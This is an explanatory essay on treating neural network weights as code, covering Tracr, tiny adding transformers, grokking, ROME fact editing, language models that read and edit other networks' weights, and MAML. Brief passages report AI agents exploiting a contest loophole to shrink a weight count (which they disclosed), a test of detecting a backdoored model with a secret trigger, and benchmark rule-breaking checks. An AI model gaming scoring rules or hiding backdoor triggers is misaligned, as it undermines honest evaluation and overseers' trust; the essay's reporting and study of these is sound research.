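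The other two lines become an attention layer. Tracr sets its weights so that each position gives a very high score to itself and to earlier positions, and a score of zero to later ones. The transformer converts these scores into shares that add up to 1, so position 3 gives a third of its attention to each of the first three positions. The layer then averages their `is_x` values, (1 + 0 + 0) / 3, and writes 1/3 in the slot for `share`.

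Tracr preserves the meaning of the source program, but the user must fix the possible letters and the maximum length in advance. The weights are unusually readable because each variable has its own slots and most weights are zero. Lindner and colleagues built Tracr mainly so that researchers could test interpretability methods on networks whose workings they already know.

RASP may also help predict what training finds. Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that a transformer tends to handle longer inputs than it saw in training if a short RASP-like program solves the task at every length. They then got transformers to add numbers longer than those in training by changing the format of the examples so that a shorter program would work.

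### The smallest transformer that can add

Addition is a good task for comparing what a network can represent with what it can learn, because people already know a program for it. In early 2026, the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer that could add two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code's transformer had 6,080 weights and Codex's had 1,644. Papailiopoulos then turned the task into an open contest called AdderBoard, which ranks trained and hand-coded networks separately.

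To add two numbers, a network has to line up the matching digits, add each pair and carry. If the input is ten digits, a plus sign, ten more digits and an equals sign, each digit of the second number comes exactly 11 places after the matching digit of the first. Some entries therefore label positions with points on a circle, and the labels repeat every 11 places. Matching digits get the same label, so attention can find them together.

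Carrying is harder, because a carry can affect many later columns. But the network writes its answer one digit at a time, and each digit becomes part of its input. To add 58 and 67, it starts with the units, adding 8 and 7 and writing 5. For the next column, it can subtract the digit it wrote from the sum of the previous pair, which gives 8 + 7 − 5 = 10. This difference is always 9 or 10 if the pair produced a carry, and 0 or −1 otherwise, so a simple threshold detects the carry. The network adds the carried 1 to 5 and 6 and writes 2. Since 5 + 6 − 2 = 9, it carries again and writes 1, so the answer in the usual order is 125.

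Designers can also choose a quite different algorithm. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes a hand-coded network with 36 weights that writes the sum from left to right. Its attention fades by a factor of ten with each position, which gives the digits their place values, so the network can hold the whole sum in a single number. It then repeatedly picks the digit that best fits what remains. This requires 11 decimal digits of precision, while the usual 32-bit numbers have about 7. The designer doubts that training could find this solution, partly because it relies on such large internal values that training would probably be unstable.

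The records have fallen quickly. In April 2026, the best hand-coded entry on AdderBoard had 10 weights and the best trained entry had 62, although *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) had described a trained network with 57 in March. In October, *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reported a network with five weights. An AI agent designed it in eight minutes for $1.05, by reasoning and writing code instead of training the network.

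| Network | Weights | What set the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Codex's first attempt | 1,644 | Training |
| Best trained entry on AdderBoard, April 2026 | 62 | Training |
| Zarechnev, March 2026 | 57 | Training |
| Best hand-coded entry on AdderBoard, April 2026 | 10 | Design |
| Ganesan, October 2026 | 5 | Design by an AI agent |

Every network in the table with 62 or fewer weights got all 10,010 test sums right. The five-weight network shows that this architecture can represent addition, at least on the sums tested, but it doesn't show that gradient descent would find those five weights.

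### Where the code ends and the weights begin

AdderBoard needs rules to stop people from hiding the addition in ordinary code. The network must use attention and generate its answer one token at a time, and the code that runs it can't pair up digits or keep track of a carry. Under Papailiopoulos's test, an entry is legitimate if its inference code could perform a different task with only the weights changed.

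This is a good practical test of where code ends and weights begin, because whatever has to change when the task changes counts as weights. A language model passes easily, but a Python program that adds two numbers fails, since making it sort a list would require new instructions.

The smallest adders also pass it, but less convincingly. Their architecture includes a position label that repeats every 11 places because the numbers being added have ten digits. Few other choices of the five numbers in Ganesan's network would make it do anything useful. So part of the program for addition is in the architecture rather than the weights, and AdderBoard doesn't count that part.

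The score also depends on the counting rules. AdderBoard counts a weight once even if the network uses it in several places, and it doesn't count fixed position labels. The network with 36 weights has 95 if every non-zero weight counts. Its designer also made a nine-weight version, in *TinyAdder*, and admits that it pushes the limits of the rules. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* sets stricter rules for a similar contest, in which frozen weights count and the organisers' own code generates the answers.

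In the session after the five-weight design, Ganesan's agents lowered the count from five to one by turning the other four weights into constants in the Python code. The network still depended on all five numbers, so Ganesan restored the count to five. The agents had disclosed the loophole themselves.

### How much help does training need?

The gap between 57 and 5 weights is partly due to the extra weights a network needs to be learnable, but the two networks also have different architectures, and nobody has proved that either number is a minimum. Zarechnev estimated that learnability required 1.43 times as many weights, because the best hand-coded networks he knew of had 36 to 40. The same comparison would now give a factor of more than 11, only because designers have since found smaller hand-coded solutions.

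The trained networks also depend on a lot of design. Zarechnev started from someone else's 242-weight architecture and reduced it in twelve steps, often after inspecting the trained weights for parts that did little or duplicated each other. He placed the ten digits on an arc of a circle, which takes only three numbers, instead of letting the network learn two numbers for each digit. The network uses one set of ten weights for three purposes. All 57 weights start from random values, but the architecture already rules out most ways to fail.

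The training examples also had to be designed. A carry from the units through all nine other columns occurs in only about one random pair in two billion, so training on random sums would practically never include one. Zarechnev started with shorter numbers and made 80% of the early examples heavy on carries, then gradually reduced that share to zero. This curriculum worked for all three random seeds he tried with 74 weights, whereas an earlier version had worked for about one seed in ten with 75. Since the network had hardly changed, the gain was almost entirely in learnability.

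Adding weights doesn't remove the need to guide training. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) describes transformers with about 205,000 weights that check sums of 8- to 12-digit binary numbers. To get strong models, the researchers supplied the intermediate results for each column as extra targets during training. In effect, this taught the networks the algorithm, though nobody wrote it into the weights.

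### An algorithm that nobody designed

Zarechnev put the digits on a circle by design, but networks can also learn a circular arrangement in training. The best-studied case is modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, so that 8 + 6 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing.

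The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of late jump grokking.

By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It turns each number into a point on a circle, as on a clock face, and stores the sine and cosine of the angle. It then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

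cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Their cosines are −0.5 and −1, and their sines are −0.87 and 0. The formulas give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 for the sum, which is the point at 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network scores each answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and this point, so the right answer, 2, gets the highest possible score of 1.

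With 113 numbers on one circle, however, the neighbouring answers would score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. The network therefore uses five circles at once, with a different angle between consecutive numbers on each. If the circles have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 in total and the next number scores about −2.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this explanation by interfering with the network. Removing the five frequencies (the step sizes around the circles) reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. Replacing the network's output scores with the formula's lowered the loss on unseen pairs. These results are strong evidence that the network used the formula and that the rest of what it computed was mostly noise.

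They also found that the trigonometric mechanism grew gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, and that accuracy jumped when those answers faded. Weight decay, a part of the training code that keeps shrinking the weights, caused the fading. Without such a penalty, grokking didn't occur. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the usual explanation as a competition in which weight decay favours the more efficient mechanism. This account correctly predicted that a network could lose its general solution, which happens when training continues on too few examples.

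### Similar networks, different algorithms

Training doesn't always produce this algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called it the Clock and found another, which they named the Pizza. A Pizza network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle and works out the answer from the slice that contains it. This goes wrong when the points are opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums are different. Using several circles mostly solves this problem. Accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

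The architecture influences which algorithm training finds. The Clock multiplies numbers that depend on the inputs, which attention makes possible. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the attention with a constant, training produced the Pizza, which only needs absolute values that ReLU units can easily compute. Other networks learned more complicated methods, or several imperfect copies of the Pizza at once.

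This makes it risky to identify an algorithm from a good fit. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) fitted the Clock's trigonometric functions to artificial Pizza outputs, and they still explained 81% of the variation. A more specific test checks whether the score for the right answer depends on the distance between the two inputs, as it does for the Pizza. By this test, the paper's modular-addition networks all resembled the Clock, whichever learning rule trained them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also reports trigonometric patterns in the weights after every run from a random start. Training seems to find circles very reliably on this task, but networks can use them in different ways.

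### Is deep learning a search for programs?

Furman suspects that modular addition is a clear example of a general pattern. He hypothesizes that deep learning succeeds because it is a form of program synthesis, a search for simple programs that explain the data. In computer science, the term usually refers to software that constructs source code. He uses "program" to mean a solution built from simple pieces that each take only a few inputs, not the code that defines the architecture. He compares the architecture to a configurable chip, and the weights to the settings that turn it into a particular circuit.

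Furman's direct evidence includes work by Chris Olah and colleagues, who traced a dog-head detector in the image classifier InceptionV1 back to detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. Furman admits that such clean results are rare, so much of his case is indirect. If networks are too small to represent arbitrary functions but still succeed at real tasks, those tasks must have some structure that lets smaller networks represent them. Programs have such a structure, and any program that fits in a reasonably small logic circuit also fits in a reasonably small network.

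He also cites a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained the same image classifier once on correct labels and once on random ones. It fitted both but generalised only from the correct labels. Furman argues that because the architecture had room to memorise everything, training must favour simple solutions when they exist.

The rival view is that networks are function approximators. Training only rewards a low loss, which a patchwork of rules of thumb can achieve without any clean program. Arithmetic in language models seems to fit this view better. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes Nikankin and colleagues' finding that many units each respond to particular patterns in the numbers, and together produce the answer as a "bag of heuristics". According to *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026),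 evidence for conventional algorithms in large language models is still limited, and the models probably use a mixture of algorithms and heuristics.

Furman replies that a network can look messy and still run a program. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed in 2017 that the standard methods of neuroscience couldn't explain the chip in an old Atari games console, even though it ran programs. This is a fair warning against concluding too much from a failure to find a program in a network. But it also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since any such failure could be due to the methods. And on Furman's broad definition, even a bag of heuristics might count as a program. The real difference between the two views is whether training favors a short general procedure over a long collection of special cases.

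Inputs outside the training range are a better test, because a general procedure should still work there. Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, trained networks to infer rules, such as shifting a sequence by a certain number of places, from examples. After training on shifts of one to five places, all the standard methods they compared scored 100% on shifts in that range, but at most 3% on shifts of six to ten.

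They did much better with an architecture that must express its solution as a series of reusable operations and uses gradient steps to search for the right series. This suggests that training can find general procedures, but often needs an architecture or a penalty that makes the alternatives harder. Modular addition can't settle whether training finds general procedures, because there are no numbers beyond the 113 it uses. The 57-weight adder has position labels for only ten digits per number, whereas Python's `a + b` works for numbers of any length that fits in memory.

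The program in a network also has no exact definition. A lookup table and the trigonometric algorithm can give the same answers for all 12,769 pairs, so the program must depend on the weights and not just on the function from inputs to outputs. But weights can change gradually from values that implement the table to values that implement the algorithm, and Furman sees no natural point along the way where one program becomes the other. He hopes mathematicians can solve this with tools from algebraic geometry.

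## Can weights be read and written like code?

A programmer fixes a program by finding the line that causes the problem and changing it. Doing the same with a trained network requires knowing which weights cause a behaviour, what else those weights do, and what values they should have instead. People can work this out for small networks and for some parts of large ones. In November 2026, researchers reported that language models can do some of this work, and other groups soon began testing how much.

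### How far people can read trained weights

In most networks, every unit connects to every unit in the neighbouring layers, and training spreads even simple concepts over many units. A single unit can also help represent several unrelated features, which researchers call superposition. This makes it hard to match parts of a network with particular abilities, as t3n's *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box* explains.

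In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the networks themselves easier to read. They trained language models in which almost all weights had to be zero, so that each unit had few connections. For some simple tasks, people could follow the connections that remained. One such task was to close a Python string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. One part of a sparse model detected quotation marks, and another recorded whether they were single or double. Attention then copied the type from the opening mark to the end of the string.

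A programmer might have written the same algorithm. But sparse models are much less capable than ordinary ones that use similar amounts of compute. Gao estimated, according to t3n, that this model was at best about as good as GPT-1, which OpenAI built in 2018.

### Changing a single fact

Researchers can edit some behaviours without being able to explain the whole model. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one fact in a language model, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands.

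ROME treats one weight matrix W in the middle of the model as a memory. The matrix receives a key k, a list of numbers that represents the subject, and returns a value Wk, which carries information about that subject. To make the key k\* return a new value v\*, ROME replaces W with

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The first bracket is the difference between the new value and the old one. The rest of the added term determines how much of this change each key receives. C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, so it reflects which kinds of keys are common, and C⁻¹ reduces the edit's effect on them. The edit is "rank-one" because the added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row.

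Suppose W has only two weights, (2, 5), and the value is a single number. For the key (0.8, 0.6), W returns 4.6, and an editor wants it to return 5.6. If all kinds of keys are equally common, the formula gives the weights (2.8, 5.6), which return 5.6. But the value for the key (0, 1) also rises, from 5 to 5.6.

Now suppose the second number in a key is typically ten times as large as the first, and the two vary independently around zero. The formula then gives about (3.24, 5.01). It limits changes to the values for common keys by allowing larger changes for rare ones. The value for (0, 1) hardly changes, but the value for (1, 0) rises from 2 to 3.24, a larger change than the editor wanted for the original key.

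Meng and colleagues got k\* by averaging the key over several texts that mention the subject. They used gradient descent to find a v\* that made the model give the new answer, then used the formula to set the weights. In GPT-2 XL, one of the models they edited, the matrix has about 10 million weights, and an edit typically changes all of them.

Later studies found several side effects of editing. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues showed that edited models often failed to update facts that followed from the new one. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome might still place it in France. Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found that mentioning the edited subject could make a model give the new answer to an unrelated question. In 2024, Akshat Gupta and colleagues made many edits in a row to the same model. It gradually lost earlier edits and other abilities, then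 broke down abruptly.

Locating a fact in the weights also turned out to be a poor guide to editing it. Peter Hase and colleagues found almost no relationship between the layers where Meng's method located facts and the layers where edits worked best.

### Repairing a language model

Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT posted *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* on 2 November 2026. They call it weight-space programming when a general-purpose language model reads or writes another network's weights without gradient descent. They used GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September.

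In their best-known result, Astra repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model from Alibaba with about 0.8 billion weights. On maths problems, Qwen often repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of space. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, Astra could inspect the weights in Python and try the model on practice problems, with at most 50 rounds of forward passes. It traced the repetition to a direction in Qwen's internal activity, a particular combination of numbers that layers 15 and 19 were adding to. Astra then weakened that direction by changing 131,072 weights in those layers, or 0.016% of the model. Inc. Russia reports that the session took about 20.3 hours.

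| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (hard maths problems) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Maths answers that hit the limit of 32,768 tokens | 93% | 33.1% |

The edit probably didn't teach Qwen any mathematics. Before the edit, Qwen finished about 7% of its MATH-500 answers and scored 7.9%, so the loops alone could explain the low score. After the edit, it finished about 67% of them.

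An attempt on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely got into loops, supports this explanation. Its MATH-500 score rose from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) attributes the small gain to ordinary arithmetic and algebra mistakes, which had no single local cause that Astra could remove.

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites two further criticisms. Curtis Pyke found that Qwen's improvement shrinks sharply when people change how the model picks words from its probabilities. Matthew Honnibal noted that only three of the MIT experiments used raw weights alone, while all the experiments on language models also used Python.

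Astra may also have learned the methods from people. In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez says Astra's abilities probably emerged only because it had trained on earlier experiments by human researchers. If so, the repair would be just as useful, but Astra would be more like a trained engineer than a system with special access to what weights mean.

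### A game strategy in 815 weights

Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute spent three days repeating and extending the MIT experiments. In one experiment, Astra had to write all 20,486 weights of a network that plays a miniature version of Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against bricks. Astra had the game's code but couldn't run anything. The original network scored 517, and the three networks Astra wrote scored 514, 550 and 307.

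Takehi and colleagues had also trained a network of the same architecture for 500 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and scored only 25. That score probably understates how well training can do. Goworek and colleagues cite a study in which well-tuned PPO scored about 679, although that study's setup and scoring may differ.

Astra was not simply recalling a network from its training data. Goworek and colleagues also asked it for networks for a mirrored version of the game and an upside-down one. The network for the standard game scored almost nothing on these versions, but the networks Astra wrote for them averaged 515.

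The original Breakout network has only 815 non-zero weights and uses 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. Two of these track the ball's direction, and the other four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column, and nothing in the network responds to the bricks.

Some of the weights are as large as 1,000, whereas in a PPO-trained network nearly all the weights are set, with a typical size of 0.08. Large weights can turn units into switches. For example, the function tanh, which many networks use, squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. With a weight of 0.08, the inputs 1 and 2 give about 0.08 and 0.16, so the output still depends on the input's size, but with a weight of 1,000 both inputs give 1, so the unit is on in either case.

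Goworek and colleagues then asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to translate the network back into Python without running it. The two models worked separately, and each finished within about six minutes. Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The models could also translate a network that Opus 5.5 had written. That network's weights of ±3 didn't always switch units fully on or off, so the translation was exact only for boards that can occur in the game.

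Finding a strategy is easier for these models than putting it into weights. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, wrote a Python program that scored 580 on Breakout, while its network scored about 31. Even Astra's networks score only half to two-thirds as much as its programs.

Handwritten digits are harder because nobody has a short program for recognising them. Astra designed detectors for strokes, loops and other patches of ink, and matched them against several versions of each digit. Its networks averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of every digit gave 82%, and training a network of the same architecture gave 97%. Those two methods used real images and Astra had none, so the gap partly reflects how much information the data supplies. Lillicrap and Kording's point about balloons and clowns applies here too, since no short formula generates all the ways people write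 a 9.

### Adding a word to a trained network

Editing a trained network can damage its existing abilities, a risk that doesn't arise when writing a network from scratch. *WeightCode* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could add to a working network by having Claude Opus 5.5 write programs that edit trained networks. Each program p takes the network's weights W and information I about the new task, and calculates new weights W′ = p(W, I). The program can run the network but can't use gradients. Opus could test up to eight candidate edits per session.

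One of the networks translated commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. During training it had seen "jump" only on its own, and it couldn't carry out any command that combined "jump" with other words. Opus received the grammar of the commands and found a small edit. The editing program replaced the embedding of "jump" (the list of numbers that represents the word in the network) with the average of the embeddings of "walk", "look" and "run", and added the weights needed to output the jump action.

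This changed 257 weights and raised accuracy on the new combinations from 0% to 99.8%, without affecting the old commands. Training on examples generated from the same grammar reached 99.6% but changed 152,718 weights. The edit could be small because the network could already handle words such as "twice" and only had to treat "jump" like the other verbs.

Another program helped an image classifier handle noisy images. It rewrote a few little-used units as gates, which detected the effect of noise on the network's internal activity and subtracted it. The main gate worked much like an `if` statement, opening on 99.5% of noisy image patches and 0.5% of clean ones. When Li and colleagues removed all the gates, the network returned to its original accuracy. Holding them open lowered accuracy on clean images by 5 percentage points.

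Knowing which weights to change wasn't enough. Li and colleagues trained exactly the weights that the noise program had changed, starting from their original values, but gradient descent produced a gain of only 3.6 points, compared with about 32 for the program.

### Why copying an edit fails

Programmers can often copy a function into another project, but the numbers in a weight edit depend on the network it was made for. In the tripling example, the weights (1, 3) and (3, 1) both triple every positive number. Adding 1 to the second weight makes the first network quadruple these numbers, because 1 × 4 = 4, but makes the other multiply them by 6, because 3 × 2 = 6. The instruction "set the second weight to 4 divided by the first" makes both networks quadruple them.

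Li and colleagues found the same in larger networks. They took ten editing programs for image classifiers and ran each on five networks with the same architecture but different random starts. On average, the programs produced between 83% and 110% of their original gains. When the researchers copied the numerical changes instead, the average effect ranged from a loss of 1.42 percentage points to a gain of 0.01. Matching up similar units before copying helped little.

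Copying the edits did work between networks that shared pretrained starting weights. In two such tests, the copied edits kept 87% and 96% of the gain from rerunning the program. The number sequences that transmitted misalignment between models had a similar limit.

Editing programs can also interfere with each other. One program, written to improve performance on low-contrast images, overwrote units that were idle on clean images. An earlier edit for noisy images had put its noise gate in two of those units, so the contrast program overwrote the gate and made the network fail on 1,224 of 4,000 noisy test images. Opus did better when it could inspect the edited network and the earlier program's code. All six contrast programs it wrote this way left the gate unchanged.

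### Reading or recognising?

A language model can identify a network without following its computation. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra and Opus 5.5 the weights of four game-playing networks, and both named the right game every time. But a person can get much of the same information from a simple heatmap of the first layer. If nothing ever appears in some part of the board, the weights for that part receive no gradient and keep their small starting values, so the other weights show where objects appeared during training.

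The researchers then trained networks on new games. In their version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra located all nine holes and identified the game, but it wrongly inferred that the player collects a mole by stepping on it. The player hits the mole with an action that does nothing elsewhere in the game. The first layer shows where moles appear, but not this rule.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) found a similar pattern with image classifiers. Ahmed gave Opus 5.5 about 125,000 weights as plain text, without tools. Opus was good at local calculations. For example, one network stored a running value that starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its old value at each training step. Opus inferred from values near 0.729, or 0.9³, that the network had trained for about three steps.

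Its interpretations were less reliable. CIFAR-10 is a well-known dataset of images in ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals. Opus recognised a network trained on it and named all ten outputs. Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs. Opus still found which four belonged together, but it named them according to CIFAR-10's usual order, so it called an automobile a deer. It also mistook a highly accurate satellite-image classifier for an animal classifier and labelled the output for trees "frog".

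Ahmed ran most of these tests only once and never asked Opus to calculate a network's output for a specific image. It may also be unrealistic to expect anyone to trace 125,000 weights in a single answer without tools. But correctly naming the dataset is weak evidence that a model has followed the computation, especially if the dataset is famous.

The same weakness affects safety checks. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two small language models and asked which one they had trained to produce gibberish after a secret keyword. Astra picked the right model in all 10 runs when the harmful examples were part of training from the start. When they came at the end, it was right in 7 of 10 runs, which could be luck. It never found the keyword or described the behaviour.

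### What the models still can't repair

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested language models on 42 tasks that involve reading or changing weights. Its system recorded each calculation with the weights and gave a score of zero to any run that appeared to break the rules, for instance by using gradient descent. Nobody has yet reviewed those runs, so the true scores may be higher.

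| Task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying what a network does or has learned | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Writing a network from zero | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Repairing a network | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Telling impossible edits from difficult ones | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Compressing a network without data | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Scores run from 0 to 1. GPT-6.1 Sol attempted only 9 of the 13 repair tasks. On tasks that involved repairing a language model, no agent came close to matching a solution found with gradients. Four of the tasks involved reasoning loops like Qwen's, and Opus scored above zero on three of them. Astra did not take part, so these results don't contradict its repair of Qwen, but they suggest that such repairs aren't yet routine.

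The results on impossible edits are more worrying for anyone who wants to use weight editing as a tool. The Claude models did about as well as random guessing at distinguishing a blocked ability, like Qwen's, from one that a model never had. An editor who can't tell them apart may spend hours looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

### Editing without a language model

Once someone has diagnosed a fault, fixing it may not require a language model. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (Yao, 2026) uses a fixed procedure that compares a network's internal activity in good and bad runs, calculates and applies an edit, and undoes it if a test shows no improvement.

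One of its edits weakens an unwanted direction, given by the unit vector u, by replacing the weight matrix W with (I − αuuᵀ)W. If a layer outputs (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), then α = 1 changes the output to (0, 4), while α = 0.5 changes it to (1.5, 4). The edit also impairs any other abilities that use that direction.

To address Qwen's loops, Yao mainly changed the weights that determine when the model ends its reasoning. The edit made Qwen more likely to stop when its internal activity looked repetitive. On a sample of MATH-500 problems, Qwen's score rose from 9.6% to 29.6%. The 29.6% isn't comparable with the 48.1% after Astra's edit, because Yao limited answers to 1,408 tokens instead of 32,768.

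Yao also damaged an image network in six ways and compared the procedure with Qwen3.8-27B, a larger language model that had the same repair tools. The procedure chose the right repair in 15 of 18 trials, and the language model in 6. That is a good argument for using a script on known kinds of faults. But Yao designed the procedure for these kinds of faults, and the language model was much weaker than Astra. Astra's main contribution to the Qwen repair may have been the diagnosis, which a fixed procedure can only make if someone has anticipated the problem.

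Yao also proves a limit on edits to a single layer, which can only recombine what earlier layers compute. In the tripling example, no value of the second weight could correct the answers for negative inputs. This limit doesn't apply to edits across several layers, but those are harder to calculate without gradients.

### Compiling a description into weights

People could describe what they want a network to do and have another network produce the weights, instead of editing the weights themselves. In *Program-as-Weights*, Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026) propose this for tasks that are hard to express as exact rules, such as picking out important lines in a log or repairing badly formatted data. Programmers often send such tasks to a large language model over the internet, which costs money and can give different results from one day to the next.

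In their system, a trained compiler turns an ordinary-language description of a task into a small set of weights, called an adapter. The adapter specialises a fixed, smaller model for that task, and the adapted model can run on the user's computer. As with ordinary software, people write the source once, compile it and reuse the result.

Unlike Tracr, which compiles a language with exact rules, this compiler has to interpret phrases such as "important log lines". Nobody can prove that the adapter preserves the meaning of such a phrase, because the phrase is ambiguous in some cases. The compiler's own weights also come from training, so its mistakes can be as hard to explain as those of any other network. In this system, the description is the code and the adapter is more like a binary file, so a programmer who wants a different result would normally rewrite the description and recompile it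 instead of editing the adapter.

### Which weights behave like code?

Language models that can choose their own architecture tend to make weights that are easy to trace. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) asked three language models to write models that answer multiple-choice science questions. All three built tables instead of transformers. Each row contained one fact, for example that hollow bones make birds light enough to fly. A fixed procedure then looked for the answer whose words best matched the facts relevant to the question.

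Opus 5.5's first table got 50.8% of the questions right. Using only the best row for each possible answer still gave 49.1%, so people can usually trace an answer to a single fact. Removing a random row changed about one answer out of 3,530. The rows share few words, so they rarely interfere with each other. In the ROME example, this is like having only the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), where changing the value for one doesn't affect the other. When Opus wrote the same facts into a transformer, the keys overlapped, and the model did worse than a plain keyword search.

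Changing only a few weights doesn't guarantee this kind of separation. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) had four language models edit a smaller one so that it could do simple word and number tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Gemini 4 Argon's edits tended to make the smaller model worse at other tasks, even though two of them changed just 4,478 weights each.

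Many of the edits added units that worked like an `if` statement, detecting the format of the prompt and then pushing the model towards the right kind of answer. Claude Fable 5.1's completed edits averaged 88.5%, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning, but accuracy fell to 13% when the researchers worded the prompt as a question and answer. With that wording, fine-tuning a similarly small part of the model scored 48%. In a separate test, the researchers showed the editors four wordings and scored them on all four. Average accuracy across the wordings rose from 32% to 78%, but the typical edit grew to about 8.7 million weights.

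Weights are most like code when each one has a separate job and someone knows what that job is, as in Ok and Lee's tables and Astra's Breakout network. Only some parts of ordinary trained networks are like this. Opus could teach a network to combine "jump" with other words because the network already had a mechanism for verbs, and Astra could repair Qwen because much of the problem came from one direction. Even then, the program that calculates an edit is usually more like code than the edit itself, since people can read the program and run it on another network.

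Readable weights are still much less capable than ordinary trained weights. The best table in Ok and Lee's experiments reached 54.4% after four rounds of improvement, while Qwen3.5-0.8B reached 82.1% on the same questions after fine-tuning.

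## When a network learns to learn, where does the learning algorithm come from?

In ordinary training, people write the learning algorithm. They choose gradient descent, a step size and a way to pick the starting weights. In meta-learning, training makes some of these choices, so it produces a way of learning new tasks.

Meta-learning has two loops. The inner loop learns one task from that task's examples. The outer loop runs the inner loop on many tasks, measures how well it learned, and adjusts whatever shapes the learning. If φ (phi) stands for the numbers it adjusts, the outer loop looks for the φ that minimises

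average over tasks of L(learn(D; φ))

Here D is the set of examples from one task, learn(D; φ) is what the inner loop produces from them, and L is the loss on further examples from the same task. The optimisation is nested because computing the outer loss even once requires running a whole learning process. In a commentary in *Nature*, Lehman (2025) compares the two loops to evolution, which took billions of years to shape how people learn within a lifetime.

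The source of the learning algorithm depends on what φ is. φ can be a set of starting weights, a rule for changing weights, or the weights of a network that learns from its input while its weights stay fixed.

### A better place to start

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, which learns only the starting weights. The training code picks a batch of tasks and, for each one, takes one or a few gradient steps from the same starting weights. It then measures the loss of the adapted weights on new examples and changes the starting weights to lower that loss. After this training, a new task needs only ordinary gradient descent.

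Suppose a model has a single weight θ, and each task has the loss ½a(θ − c)². The best value for the task is c, and a sets how steeply the loss rises on either side. One task is shallow, with a = 1 and c = 0, and the other is steep, with a = 9 and c = 1. Joint training, which simply adds the two losses together, minimises

½θ² + ½ · 9(θ − 1)²

The slope of this sum is θ + 9(θ − 1), which is zero at θ = 0.9. That is close to the steep task's best value of 1, because an error on that task adds nine times as much to the sum as an equal error on the other task.

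MAML minimises the losses after a gradient step instead. With a step size of 0.1, one step multiplies the distance to c by 1 − 0.1a, which is 0.9 for the shallow task and 0.1 for the steep one. The sum becomes

½(0.9θ)² + ½ · 9(0.1(θ − 1))² = ½(0.81θ² + 0.09(θ − 1)²)

and its minimum is at θ = 0.1.

| Starting weight | Total loss before the step | Shallow task after it | Steep task after it | Total loss after the step |
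|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (joint training) | 0.45 | 0.328 | 0.0005 | 0.329 |
| 0.1 (MAML) | 3.65 | 0.004 | 0.036 | 0.041 |

On the steep task, one step takes the weight nearly all the way to its best value, so it hardly matters how far away the weight starts. The same step barely moves the weight on the shallow task, so the weight has to start close to that task's best value. MAML's starting point is about eight times worse than the other starting point before the step and about eight times better after it.

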